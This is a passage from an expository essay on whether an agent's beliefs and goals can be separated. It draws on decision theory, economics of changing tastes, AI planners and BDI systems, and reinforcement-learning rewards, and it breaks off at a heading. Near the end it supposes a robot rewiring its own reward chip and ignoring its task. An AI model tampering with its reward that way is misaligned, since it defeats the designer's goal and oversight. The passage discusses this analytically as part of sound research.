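| Waiting list or rejection | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |

In the new description, she thinks an offer is three times as likely as a rejection, but a rejection would be three times as bad as an offer would be good. Her preference order is unchanged. Depending on c, the offer can have any probability strictly between 0 and 0.5. The waiting list has probability 0.5 for every c, because it is exactly as welcome as no news. Her preferences therefore restrict her beliefs far more than the umbrella seller's bets restrict his, since those bets are compatible with any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1.

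If utility has no upper or lower bound, c must be 0. With a positive c, a bad enough proposition would make cU + d negative, and with a negative c, a good enough one would. Setting c to 0 makes d equal to 1, which leaves every probability unchanged and allows only the usual changes to the zero and unit of utility. A bound on just one side allows some other pairs of probability and utility functions. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, describes the same division geometrically. The probabilities and their possible replacements form a cone, which has one dimension when the probabilities are unique and two when they are not.

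A theorist can also restore uniqueness by asking the agent which of two propositions is more likely. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, adding such comparisons to the preferences is one of the standard remedies. It works because, in a domain like Bolker's, two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order must be the same function, by a theorem that Steele and Stefánsson (2015) cite in *Notes to Decision Theory*. For the applicant, a single comparison is enough, since c must be 0 if she says that an offer and a rejection are equally likely. Joyce (1999) builds a representation theorem this way, with both probability comparisons and preferences among its starting points.

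### Demski's geometric reading

*Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (Demski, 2018) illustrates the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation graphically. Demski credits Scott Garrabrant with the idea and Vladimir Nesov with an earlier version from 2009. Each event is drawn as an arrow whose horizontal component is the event's probability, P, and whose vertical component, Q, is that probability multiplied by the event's value, V. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is therefore the value. If events A and B cannot both happen, adding their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B".

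Rotating the whole picture changes every probability and every value, but an agent that prefers steeper arrows keeps the same preferences as long as all the arrows still point to the right, because their order of steepness stays the same. The title is a pun on complex numbers, which mathematicians also draw as arrows.

In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or right path without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a fairly nice village. Rotating the arrows by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives these figures.

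| Path and world | P | V | P after rotation | V after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, the left path has an average value of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Afterwards the averages are about 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. But her apparent beliefs have changed in a peculiar way. Her choice of path was originally no evidence about which world she was in, whereas now the probability of Right World given that she goes left is about 75%.

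One commenter complained that actions cannot correlate with hidden facts in this way. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird but considered it a counterintuitive consequence of the axioms, and thought Savage's axioms avoid it only by "cheating". Demski later described the post's purpose more modestly, as showing that an agent can have an expected value for every event without first having a utility function over complete descriptions of the world from which to calculate those values. This seems closer to how people think, since comparing two events is much easier than comparing two worlds.

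That is a good reason to doubt that every agent begins with a utility function, but weaker evidence that belief and value are inseparable. The traveller presumably knows that her choice of path doesn't change the world she is in and gives her no information about it. Another commenter noted that this knowledge constrains the probabilities. The rotated figures violate that constraint, so they describe her incorrectly even though they predict her choice.

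### Evidence other than choice

More generally, theorists don't have to infer beliefs from preferences alone. They can also ask people what they believe, or look at what evidence people have seen and how often their predictions come true. If the umbrella seller has kept weather records for years, says that rain is 80% likely, and has made accurate forecasts in the past, it would be unreasonable to insist that he might really think the chance is 50%. Another commenter on Demski's post preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived probabilities from conditions on consistent belief before introducing utility.

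Several economists have tried to specify the extra evidence precisely. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use the preferences that the agent would have under a hypothetical probability. Suppose the umbrella seller imagines that rain has a probability of 1/2, and would then give up four units of money on a wet day to get one on a dry day. This means he values an extra unit of money four times as much on a dry day. In his real bets, however, he trades wet-day and dry-day money one for one. He must therefore think rain is four times as likely as dry weather, which gives rain a probability of 0.8.

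*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* finds that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability and does not guarantee a unique answer, whereas a system Karni and Schmeidler first designed in 1981 does guarantee one. Karni (2003), in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*, uses "introspective preferences" on hypothetical lotteries and obtains probabilities that correctly represent the agent's beliefs. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so an economist who accepts only actual choices as evidence cannot use them. Baccelli sets verbal reports aside for the same reason.

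For people this drawback seems acceptable, but there may be agents for which no further evidence exists. A betting program could store only the product of probability and utility for each prize in each state. Where the bookseller has a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 10, the program would store 5. On hearing the forecast of clear skies, it would multiply all its dry-weather entries by 44. It would bet and learn exactly as the two stallholders do, yet an engineer who read its code could not tell which of them it resembled. It would still have some knowledge separate from its goals, since the number 44 describes the forecaster, not the value of money, but its opinion about rain and its desire for money on rainy days would be a single quantity.

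### What the missing split implies about goals

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor uses these free parameters in an argument against the orthogonality thesis. But failing to identify the split between beliefs and utilities from behaviour does not show that knowledge constrains goals. Several pairs of beliefs and utilities can produce the same preferences without any pair being impossible. To show that knowledge constrains goals, one would need a set of beliefs that rules out certain utilities, and Savage's theory and Jeffrey's both allow any beliefs to be combined with any utilities.

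Redescription also cannot turn every goal into every other. Suppose one agent prefers more paperclips to fewer in every state, and another prefers fewer to more. Within a single state, multiplying the utilities of two outcomes by the same positive probability does not change which is larger, so the two agents have different utilities under every choice of probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, the condition that ad − bc be positive likewise prevents a transformation from reversing the agent's preferences. The ambiguity is between how strongly an agent cares about something and how likely the agent thinks it is, as with the umbrella seller's money and the applicant's rejection.

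## Preferences as given in economics, and the case that they are not

Economists face a version of this ambiguity whenever behaviour changes. If a family buys less beef than it did last year, its tastes may have changed, it may have read something worrying about beef, or the price may have gone up. Economists usually take tastes "as given", meaning that tastes come from outside the theory, and look elsewhere for the cause of the change.

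Robbins (1932) gave the classic defence of this practice in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He defined economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, describes this as still the most widely used definition of the subject. In one of Robbins's examples, Robinson Crusoe has a limited stock of wood. If he wants it only for a fire, his problem is purely technical. If he also wants a fence, he must decide how much wood to use for each, which depends on how much he values warmth and fencing. An economist needs to know those valuations but doesn't have to judge them or explain where they came from.

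Robbins also imagines a community of pleasure-seekers who become ascetics after a visit from a preacher like Savonarola. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can explain both changes without explaining the conversion. Robbins therefore allows tastes to change, but in his 1935 revised edition he leaves the question of why people value particular things to psychologists, or perhaps physiologists.

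### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made the much stronger assumption that tastes stay the same over time and are similar among people. They proposed that economists should therefore explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, both defined broadly enough to include the effects of knowledge and skill. They objected to approaches like Robbins's on the grounds that an economist who attributes something to taste has stopped explaining it.

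In their model, people don't want market goods for their own sake. They combine goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want, which Stigler and Becker call "commodities". One of these is the appreciation of music:

U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

Here M is the amount of music appreciation, Z is everything else the person enjoys, t is time spent on music, and S is a stock of skill that past listening builds up. The commodities are final goals, and concert tickets are a means to them.

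Suppose an hour of someone's time is worth $20. As a novice, they get one unit of music appreciation from an hour of Bach, so each unit costs $20. After years of practice, they get four units from the same hour, so each unit costs $5. They now consume more music appreciation because it is cheaper. This preserves one-way updating, since experience changes their skill but not their utility function U.

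Heroin works the other way round, because past use makes euphoria more expensive. Suppose a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first but only 5 later. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses instead of one, so heroin use rises while euphoria falls. This happens only if the user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning it falls little when the price rises. Stigler and Becker therefore argue that inelastic demand causes addiction, whereas people commonly suppose that addiction causes inelastic demand. They infer that taxes on harmful addictive goods mostly take money from addicts without reducing their use much.

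The assumption that tastes are stable is useful for prediction because it limits how an economist can explain behaviour afterwards. If tastes can change freely, a change of taste could explain any behaviour. Stigler and Becker have to find a price, an income or a skill that changed. For instance, they expect a lasting change in the economy to affect young people's behaviour more than old people's, because the old have fewer years in which to benefit from learning new skills. However, someone who thinks that young people have more flexible tastes would make the same prediction.

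Fixed tastes also make it easier to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, because an economist can use the same utility function to compare their situations before and after it. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences would have been worse off if prevented from using it. But if heroin changes what the user ultimately wants, the economist must decide whether to use the person's wants from before taking it or their current ones, and the assumption of fixed tastes leaves out this decision.

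### Wants that depend on what people consume

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argues that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He says production creates wants passively, because people want what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising. He concludes that economists can no longer assume that people in a rich society are better off when it produces more. He also thinks that wants which need advertising cannot be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

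Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that society shapes nearly all our wants. He thought the innate ones are probably just food, shelter and sex. But he argued that this doesn't make the others unimportant. People wouldn't want to read Jane Austen if nobody had written novels, yet this hardly makes literature worthless. Hayek also distinguished influencing a want from determining it. Each producer competes with many others for the consumer's attention, and consumers also learn from one another. He granted that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people wanted.

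Hayek's example refutes the idea that a want must arise spontaneously to matter, but it doesn't refute all of Galbraith's argument. Suppose an advertisement makes a man want a watch he had never thought about, and he buys it. He had no unsatisfied want for a watch before he saw the advertisement, and buying the watch only returns him to that state. To say that he has gained, we need some reason to think that wanting and having a watch is better than doing neither. Most readers can give such a reason for novels, because they are glad to have acquired the taste. But that is a judgement about which tastes are worth having, and an economist who takes tastes as given cannot make it.

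Stigler and Becker argue that advertising changes people's beliefs about a product, not their tastes. If a buyer expects a $60 necklace to bring two units of social prestige, each unit costs $30. If an advertisement persuades the buyer to expect three, the price per unit falls to $20, and the buyer may want the necklace more without caring more about prestige. Stigler and Becker allow that the new belief may be false. Acting on it may then leave the buyer worse off, so Galbraith's concern about welfare still applies, but as a concern about deception.

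The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who published a formal model of changing tastes in 1971, studied consumers whose tastes depend on what they consumed in the past. Someone used to meat might prefer it to fish, but prefer fish once they are used to fish. Using either set of tastes to judge which diet is better begs the question. He explored looking instead for a series of small changes, each of which the person welcomes with the tastes they have at that point. The meat-eater might try one fish supper a week, get used to it, and then want a second. This gives a consistent ranking only if no series of welcome steps leads back to its starting point. Even then, a person could become addicted to heroin through steps that each seemed welcome.

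Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with people who stop wanting what they can't have. Elster calls the resulting desires "adaptive preferences" and distinguishes them from desires that people deliberately reform, because the person doesn't choose the adjustment. A woman whose society bars her from university may sincerely say she doesn't want to go. If her lack of options produced that attitude, her contentment is poor evidence that her options are good enough. The fable behind the title is an ambiguous example, though, because the fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Taken literally, he has changed his belief about the grapes and still likes sweet ones.

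Samuel Bowles's 1998 survey, *Endogenous Preferences*, extended the argument from particular goods to whole economic institutions. Bowles argued that markets and other institutions affect people's motives by framing choices, offering rewards, encouraging norms, shaping the work people do and influencing how children learn from adults. For instance, the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found that people whose jobs let them direct their own work tended to value self-direction more, including in their children. Bowles distinguished lasting changes in preferences from mere responses to a new situation. For example, a trader may bargain hard at the market and share generously at home without any change in preferences.

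### East and West Germans after reunification

The division of Germany let economists study whether an economic system changes what people want. The eastern and western regions had similar incomes before 1945 and then spent about four decades under different systems. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, compared East and West Germans after reunification, using a regular survey of around 15,000 households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents rated who should provide financial protection for groups such as families, the elderly and the sick, on a scale from 1 (only the state) to 5 (only private forces).

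East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, and the difference was largest among older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the gap remained after they controlled for economic incentives, so it wasn't only because poorer people in the East stood to gain more from state support. They estimated that the two groups' views would take one to two generations to converge. One weakness of the comparison is that people who disliked state control may have been more likely to leave the East before the Berlin Wall went up, leaving a population that already favoured the state more.

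Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), added answers from 2017, 27 years after reunification. The gap still existed, and convergence had slowed. In their sample, 48% of East Germans said the government had a duty to support families, compared with 35% of West Germans. Evidence from people born after reunification suggested that parents had passed on their attitudes.

These studies call the answers "preferences", but a view about who should support families is what Dietrich and List call a derived preference. It depends partly on what someone thinks governments and markets will do. Two people who care equally about poor families could disagree because only one thinks private insurance leaves too many of them out. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), mentions communist teaching in schools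 as a possible cause. Such lessons could have shaped both pupils' values and their beliefs about capitalism.

The slow convergence is also consistent with a difference in beliefs alone. People who start with different beliefs and then see the same evidence should gradually come to agree, with each extra year changing their views less as their experience accumulates. The attitudes of those born after 1990 are harder to attribute to personal experience of communism, but parents pass on beliefs as well as tastes. The data show convincingly that an economic system can have lasting effects on what people want from the state. To show that it changed their final goals, researchers would have to compare East and West Germans who expect the same results from the same policies.

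### Investors who lived through poor returns

Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, asked whether living through bad stock market returns changes how people invest. They used data on American households from the Survey of Consumer Finances for 1960 to 2007. They calculated each household's "experienced" return as a weighted average of the returns over its lifetime (NBER, *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, 2009).

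A simple version that weights each year of life equally shows why age matters. Suppose stocks return 10% every year until a decade in which they return nothing. At the end of that decade, a 30-year-old has experienced an average return of 6.7%, and a 60-year-old has experienced 8.3%. Malmendier and Nagel found that recent returns had stronger effects than distant ones, particularly on younger people.

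After controlling for age, the year and household characteristics, Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had experienced low stock returns were less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their liquid assets into them. People with low experienced returns also said they were less willing to take financial risks, and they were more pessimistic about future returns.

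Either a taste or a belief could produce the smaller holdings. In a standard model of investment, the share of wealth that someone puts into stocks is:

share = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance)

The extra return is how much more stocks are expected to return than a safe asset, the variance measures how widely stock returns spread around their average, and risk aversion is a feature of the investor's utility function. With an extra return of 6%, a variance of 0.04 and a risk aversion of 3, the investor puts half of their wealth into stocks. Halving the expected extra return to 3% reduces the share to a quarter, and so does doubling the risk aversion to 6.

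The investors' pessimism is direct evidence that their beliefs changed. Their stated unwillingness to take risks is weaker evidence that their tastes changed too, because someone may say they don't want to take financial risks only because they expect stocks to do badly. I think changed beliefs are the better-supported explanation, although the data don't exclude a change in both. But if the investors' beliefs changed, they didn't change as an ideal reasoner's would. An ideal reasoner would not discount stock returns from before their own birth, since those returns are also evidence about how stocks behave.

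Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that the economic growth people had experienced predicted whether they held stocks if they were raised in West Germany, but not if they were raised in the East. This fits an explanation based on beliefs, since people can learn little about the stock market from growth in a planned economy. But the East Germans had also lived in a market economy for a much shorter time, so they may have had too little experience of markets for an effect to be visible.

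### When a deeper utility function explains something

An economist can always describe changing tastes as a fixed utility function with an extra input. Suppose a person has the utility function u₁ this year and u₂ next year. Define a new function V of the option x and the year:

V(x, 1) = u₁(x) and V(x, 2) = u₂(x)

The utility function V takes the date as an input, just as a state-dependent utility function can take the weather. V never changes, and someone who maximizes it each year makes the same choices as the person whose tastes change. An economist can write such a function for any change of taste, so we learn nothing about the person from the fact that one exists.

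The description becomes an explanation when researchers can measure the extra input separately from the choices, and when the economist says in advance how it changes. Hours of past listening would qualify. If a model implies that a thousand hours of Bach will double a listener's demand for concerts, the prediction could fail. But if the only sign that a person's unmeasured stock of "music capital" has grown is that they listen to more music, that growth doesn't explain the listening. Stigler and Becker partly accept this, since they call their own hypothesis "trivial" in the sense that it only tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. They defend it by its predictions, and admit it doesn't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

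Even a successful prediction wouldn't show that the deeper tastes are fixed. If we substitute M(t, S) into Stigler and Becker's utility function, we get a function of listening time in which S works like a taste for music. An economist who calls S a skill will therefore predict the same behaviour as one who calls it a taste. Evidence about S itself could decide between them. If practised listeners can pick out themes that novices miss, at least some of what changed was skill. Likewise, Robbins's ascetics may have wanted salvation all along and learned from the preacher that wine stood in the way. In that case, they should go back to drinking if they stop believing him. If they would still find wine revolting, it is more natural to say that their final goals changed.

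The choice of description matters most for welfare. A person's choices in one year reveal how V ranks the options in that year, but not whether V is higher for a contented person with few options or a discontented person with many. So we can't use V to judge whether Elster's adapted woman would be better off with the ambitions she lost. We learn more when people choose which tastes to acquire, for example by taking an opera course in the hope of coming to love opera.

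## Goals in AI planners and belief–desire–intention systems

An AI planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Programmers have built planners since the 1950s. Anyone can read a planner's goal directly, whereas economists have to infer people's tastes from their behaviour. In many planners, a person can also change the goal by editing a single line.

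### From the General Problem Solver to STRIPS

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. It uses means-ends analysis, comparing its current state with the goal, picking out a difference, and looking for an operation that reduces that difference. If the operation can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a subgoal. The webpage *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a run on a logic problem. Near the end, the current formula is "(P or Q) and R" and the target is "(Q or P) and R". The only difference is the order of P and Q, so GPS applies a rule that swaps them, then stops. The subgoals in the run are instrumental goals, and a different target formula would have produced different ones from the same rules.

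In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) adapted this method for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Their program takes a goal, a set of operators and an initial world model, which is a list of logical statements such as "box 1 is at a". Each operator has preconditions, a list of statements to delete, and a list of statements to add. For example, the operator for pushing a box from m to n requires the robot and the box to be at m. It deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n.

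The goal is also a logical formula, which STRIPS tries to prove from the current world model. If the proof fails, STRIPS uses the unfinished part to look for an operator whose added statements would let the proof continue. That operator's preconditions become the next subgoal.

Fikes and Nilsson tested STRIPS on three tasks with the same initial world model and the same operators. The robot starts in a room with three boxes and a high light switch, and the room opens onto a corridor with other rooms. The three goals, each given as a formula, were that the light is on, that the boxes are next to each other, and that the robot is at a certain spot in a different room. STRIPS found plans of six, four and five steps, respectively.

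In the plan for turning on the light, the robot needlessly climbs onto a box and back off, then pushes the box to the switch and climbs on again. Fikes and Nilsson attributed this detour to their search method, but the goal formula also didn't penalize it. The formula works like a utility function that assigns 1 to every final state in which the light is on and 0 to all others, regardless of how much effort the robot wastes.

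### Two goals for the same three blocks

In 1998 the organizers of a planning competition needed a common notation so that different planners could attempt the same problems. *PDDL*, the manual for the Planning Domain Definition Language (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), divides each task into a domain and a problem. The domain describes the "physics", meaning which facts can hold, which actions are possible and what they do. The problem adds an initial situation and a goal. According to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners require the two parts to be in separate files, although the standard does not.

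This isn't quite the division between world model and goal, because the starting facts belong to the world model but sit in the problem file beside the goal. Still, the goal has a line of its own. Suppose the domain says that a robot arm can move one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of it, either to the table or onto another block with nothing on top. Block C starts on block A, and A and B are on the table. Here are two problem files that differ only in the goal line:

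| Goal line | Tower, from the bottom up | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| (:goal (and (on B C) (on A B))) | C, B, A | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B |
| (:goal (and (on B A) (on C B))) | A, B, C | C to the table, B onto A, C onto B |

The towers are upside-down versions of each other, but both plans begin with the same move. If the user corrects the starting facts to put C on the table, each plan loses its first step, but neither goal line changes.

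Free combination, one-way updating and swappability all hold in a working planning program. The separation is easy there because programmers wrote the facts and operators before anyone supplied a goal. A system that has to gather its own knowledge in limited time must choose what to look at. To keep its knowledge independent of its goals, it would have to choose without regard to them, and so might spend time on facts they don't require.

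PDDL also separates world knowledge from goals by excluding what its manual calls "advice" about which actions to use for which goals. Most planners need such advice, but Ghallab and colleagues left it out on purpose, and joke about the "almost perverse aura of neutrality" that resulted. In their example, moving a briefcase takes its contents to a new place and away from the old one. An annotation can instruct the planner to move the briefcase when it needs to get something to a place, but never merely to get something out of a place. This advice is neither a fact about briefcases nor a goal, and it would be bad advice for someone who just wanted to clear the house. A planner tuned with a lot of such advice would still accept a new goal, but it might pursue that goal badly.

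The domain's vocabulary limits the choice of goal. PDDL requires a goal to use predicates that the domain declares, with the right number and types of arguments. The blocks domain doesn't mention colour, so the goal "A is red" would be an error in the file. An engineer would first have to add colours to the domain, and also an action such as painting if the planner is to make A red. If the engineer later describes the same world in different terms, they have to translate the old goal too.

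The 1998 manual even allowed some goals inside the domain, called safety constraints or "background goals". Its example was a software robot that must avoid deleting files with no backup on tape. Every problem in that domain would inherit this goal, regardless of the goal specified in the problem itself. The *PDDL papers* page of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) lists safety constraints among the features that the 2000 competition dropped because nobody had used them in the competition.

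A user can express an impossible goal in the planner's vocabulary. For example, "A is on B and B is on A" is grammatical, but the planner will search for a plan and fail to find one. Similarly, the expected-utility formula allows an outcome with zero probability to have a high utility.

### Intention as a third component

Belief–desire–intention (BDI) systems restrict goals more tightly. They take their name and much of their design from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. He treats an intention as a partial plan that a person is committed to. Unlike someone who merely wants to fly to Sydney on Friday, someone who has decided to go stops weighing whether to, starts working out how to get to the airport and turns down invitations for that day.

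In the systems Rao and Georgeff describe in *BDI Agents* (1995), beliefs are stored information about the environment, and desires are objectives or the payoffs attached to them. A program that manages air traffic has to act while the wind and the positions of aircraft are changing. If it recalculates the best plan after every change, it spends its time calculating instead of acting, but if it follows its first plan regardless, the plan may stop working. Rao and Georgeff therefore add intentions: the program stores its chosen plan as an intention and reconsiders it only after significant changes.

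Rao and Georgeff show how to derive beliefs, desires and intentions from an ordinary decision tree. The tree's probabilities become the beliefs, its payoffs become the desires, and the best paths through it become the intentions. Because the probabilities and payoffs determine the best paths, intentions add no information about what the agent ultimately values, and an agent that could calculate instantly would not need to store them.

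Rao and Georgeff also note that a system described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have a separate data structure for each. They recommend separate structures because these should make a system easier to build, check and maintain. Whether goals and beliefs can be changed independently is thus a design choice, and in one of their own applications they only partly can. OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, used a separate agent for each arriving aircraft. An aircraft could often reach the runway on time in several ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the programmers gave its agent only the most fuel-efficient plans. Rao and Georgeff class plans as a special kind of belief, so the preference for saving fuel was built into the agent's beliefs. An engineer who no longer wanted to save fuel would have had to rewrite the plans.

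### Goals limited by beliefs

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) specifies when an agent may drop a goal. In the strictest case, the agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can. The paper's logic represents beliefs by a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be and might turn out for all the agent knows. The agent believes whatever is true in all of these worlds. It selects some of them, and its goals are whatever is true in all the selected ones.

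An agent cannot have a goal that it is certain will fail, because the selected worlds come from those it thinks possible. But anything true in every world the agent thinks possible is also true in the selected ones, so everything it is certain of counts as a goal. If it is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, sunrise is one of its goals. A patient who wants a filling and is certain that fillings hurt also has pain as a goal.

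*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) allows an agent to believe that an action will have a side effect without having that side effect as a goal. Each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open to the agent. For every world the agent believes possible, there must be a goal world made from the same tree, usually with some branches removed. So the agent can aim only at futures it believes are open to it. However, it may also have goal worlds that match none of the worlds it believes possible. A dental patient who believes that fillings hurt can have a goal world in which they don't, so pain is not true in all of the patient's goal worlds and is not a goal.

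Their 1995 paper compares three such conditions. Suppose a traveller would like to reach an island that has only one ferry.

| Condition | What it requires | If she is unsure whether the ferry runs | If she is certain it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Whatever she believes is also a goal | Can aim for the island | Cannot |
| Strong realism | She must believe that her goal is an option | Cannot | Cannot |
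| Weak realism | She must not believe that failure is inevitable | Can aim for the island | Cannot |

Realism rules out the goal in the last column because the traveller's failure to reach the island would also count as one of her goals, and her goals have to be consistent. Strong realism seems too strict to describe people, who often pursue things that may turn out to be impossible. Under strong realism, the traveller could still adopt the goal of finding out about the ferry.

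In the Sydney system, a change of belief can remove a goal. Suppose that at 18:40 an aircraft is 100 nautical miles from the runway and has a landing slot at 19:00, so it must average 300 knots over the ground. Its top airspeed is 320 knots, so with a 10-knot headwind it can reach 310 knots over the ground and land on time. If the headwind rises to 40 knots, it can reach only 280 and will land more than a minute late. The scheduling program drops the goal of a 19:00 landing and computes a new sequence. A smaller change in the wind would not have changed the schedule, whereas classical decision theory would require a recalculation each time.

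This doesn't violate one-way updating, because landing at 19:00 was only a means to the scheduler's main objective. That objective is to land all the aircraft safely in the best order, as measured by a cost function that the wind doesn't change.

A harder case is an agent that loses a final goal. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to save a certain ship, and it comes to believe that the ship has sunk. An expected-utility maximizer keeps its utility function, although every action now has the same expected utility. If it later learns that the ship is still afloat, it tries to save the ship. The control loop in Rao and Georgeff's 1995 design ends each cycle by deleting desires that have become impossible. An agent running that loop would try to save the ship only if something gave it the desire again.

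Even so, the realism conditions constrain goals much less than a critic of the orthogonality thesis would need. They rule out goals the agent believes are impossible, but not goals it believes are cruel or pointless. An agent that believes it could either make paperclips or help people may adopt either goal.

Goals can also influence beliefs. Rao and Georgeff define a "blindly committed" agent as one that keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. In a later paper, they add that such an agent rejects any belief change that conflicts with its commitments. If the scheduler worked this way, it would reject the report of a stronger headwind. A "single-minded" agent would accept the report and drop the intention. An "open-minded" agent also drops an intention when it no longer has the goal behind it.

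### Systems that generate their own goals

A classical planner receives its goal from outside. Researchers in "goal reasoning" build systems that form and drop goals as they run. In 2010 Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described ARTUE, one such system, which they tested in a naval simulation. When events differ from what its plan predicted, ARTUE searches for an explanation, forms a new goal in response and selects which of its goals to pursue. If a cargo ship under its control met unexpected mines, for instance, ARTUE might infer that a submarine had laid them and adopt the goal of finding it.

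*Rational Agents* (Khan 2018) develops a formal language for agents whose goals have priorities and change over time. In an earlier framework by Khan and Yves Lespérance, an agent pursues the highest-priority goals that are jointly possible given what it knows, and keeps the others in case they become possible again. For example, an agent that set aside a goal involving a ship because it believed the ship had sunk would return to that goal after learning that the ship was afloat.

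One could argue that these systems still have a fixed final goal, contained in the rule that generates and ranks their other goals. This is reasonable for an agent with a fixed order of priorities, because the order serves as a utility function and evidence affects only which goals the agent currently pursues.

A rule such as "when the battery falls below 20%, adopt the goal of recharging" is hard to interpret as a final goal. If a robot had a charged battery as its final goal, it would also save power and avoid long trips away from the charger. A robot that merely has the rule will do neither, and will run its battery down to 20% every time. A theorist could write a utility function that is highest when the robot obeys its rule, but it would predict nothing that the rule doesn't already predict.

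To test whether the robot is pursuing a charged battery or only following the rule, engineers can give it an easy way to keep its battery above 20%. If it uses this option without a separate instruction, that is some evidence that it is pursuing a charged battery. If it ignores the option even though its world model correctly predicts the result, the rule is a fixed part of the program but not a final goal. Teaching this robot more about batteries would not make it save power, because it uses that knowledge only after the rule has given it a goal.

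## Reward as an external signal in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer who wants a robot to look after its battery doesn't need a goal formula or a recharging rule. The designer instead sets rewards, such as a point for a useful act and a deduction for a flat battery, and leaves the robot to learn how to behave. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, describe this situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and it then receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. In the book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a single function describes the environment:

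p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that an agent taking action a in state s will next be in state s′ and receive reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when the battery is low it can also go and recharge. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Suppose that searching finds two cans per step on average and waiting brings in one. Each search has a 50% chance of taking the battery down a level, from high to low or from low to flat, and the robot collects nothing on a step when the battery dies. A reward also counts for 10% less with each step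 of delay. The best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing an action in each state, then depends on the rewards:

| Rewards | Battery high | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| +1 per can, −3 per rescue | Search | Recharge |
| +1 per can, 0 per rescue | Search | Search |
| −1 per can, −3 per rescue | Wait | Recharge |

The office and the battery behave the same way in every row, so this is another case of free combination. Without a penalty for rescues, the robot earns the most reward by occasionally letting its battery die.

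However, the function p covers rewards as well as states. The designer uses the rewards to set a goal, but a robot that starts out ignorant has to learn them like any other fact about its surroundings. It discovers that a rescue loses it three points in the same way that it discovers how fast searching drains the battery.

### The boundary between agent and environment

Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward in the agent's environment, even when the chip that performs it sits inside the robot. They count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which includes a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and skeleton. The calculation of reward belongs there too because it defines the agent's task and "thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

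The boundary limits what the agent controls, not what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its rewards depend on its actions and still find the task difficult, just as someone can understand how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes the reward function as software that runs inside the learner at the end of each step. For example, it might look up a company's profit in a database and deliver that number as the reward. This is compatible with Sutton and Barto's textbook account, because Holtman is describing the whole system, while they define the agent more narrowly as the part that chooses actions.

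The word "must" makes their rule a condition on the model, which a real robot may not satisfy. If a robot could reach and rewire its reward chip, a modeller could add rewiring to the list of actions and give it a very high reward. The best policy in that model might be to rewire the chip and ignore cans.

### The reward hypothesis

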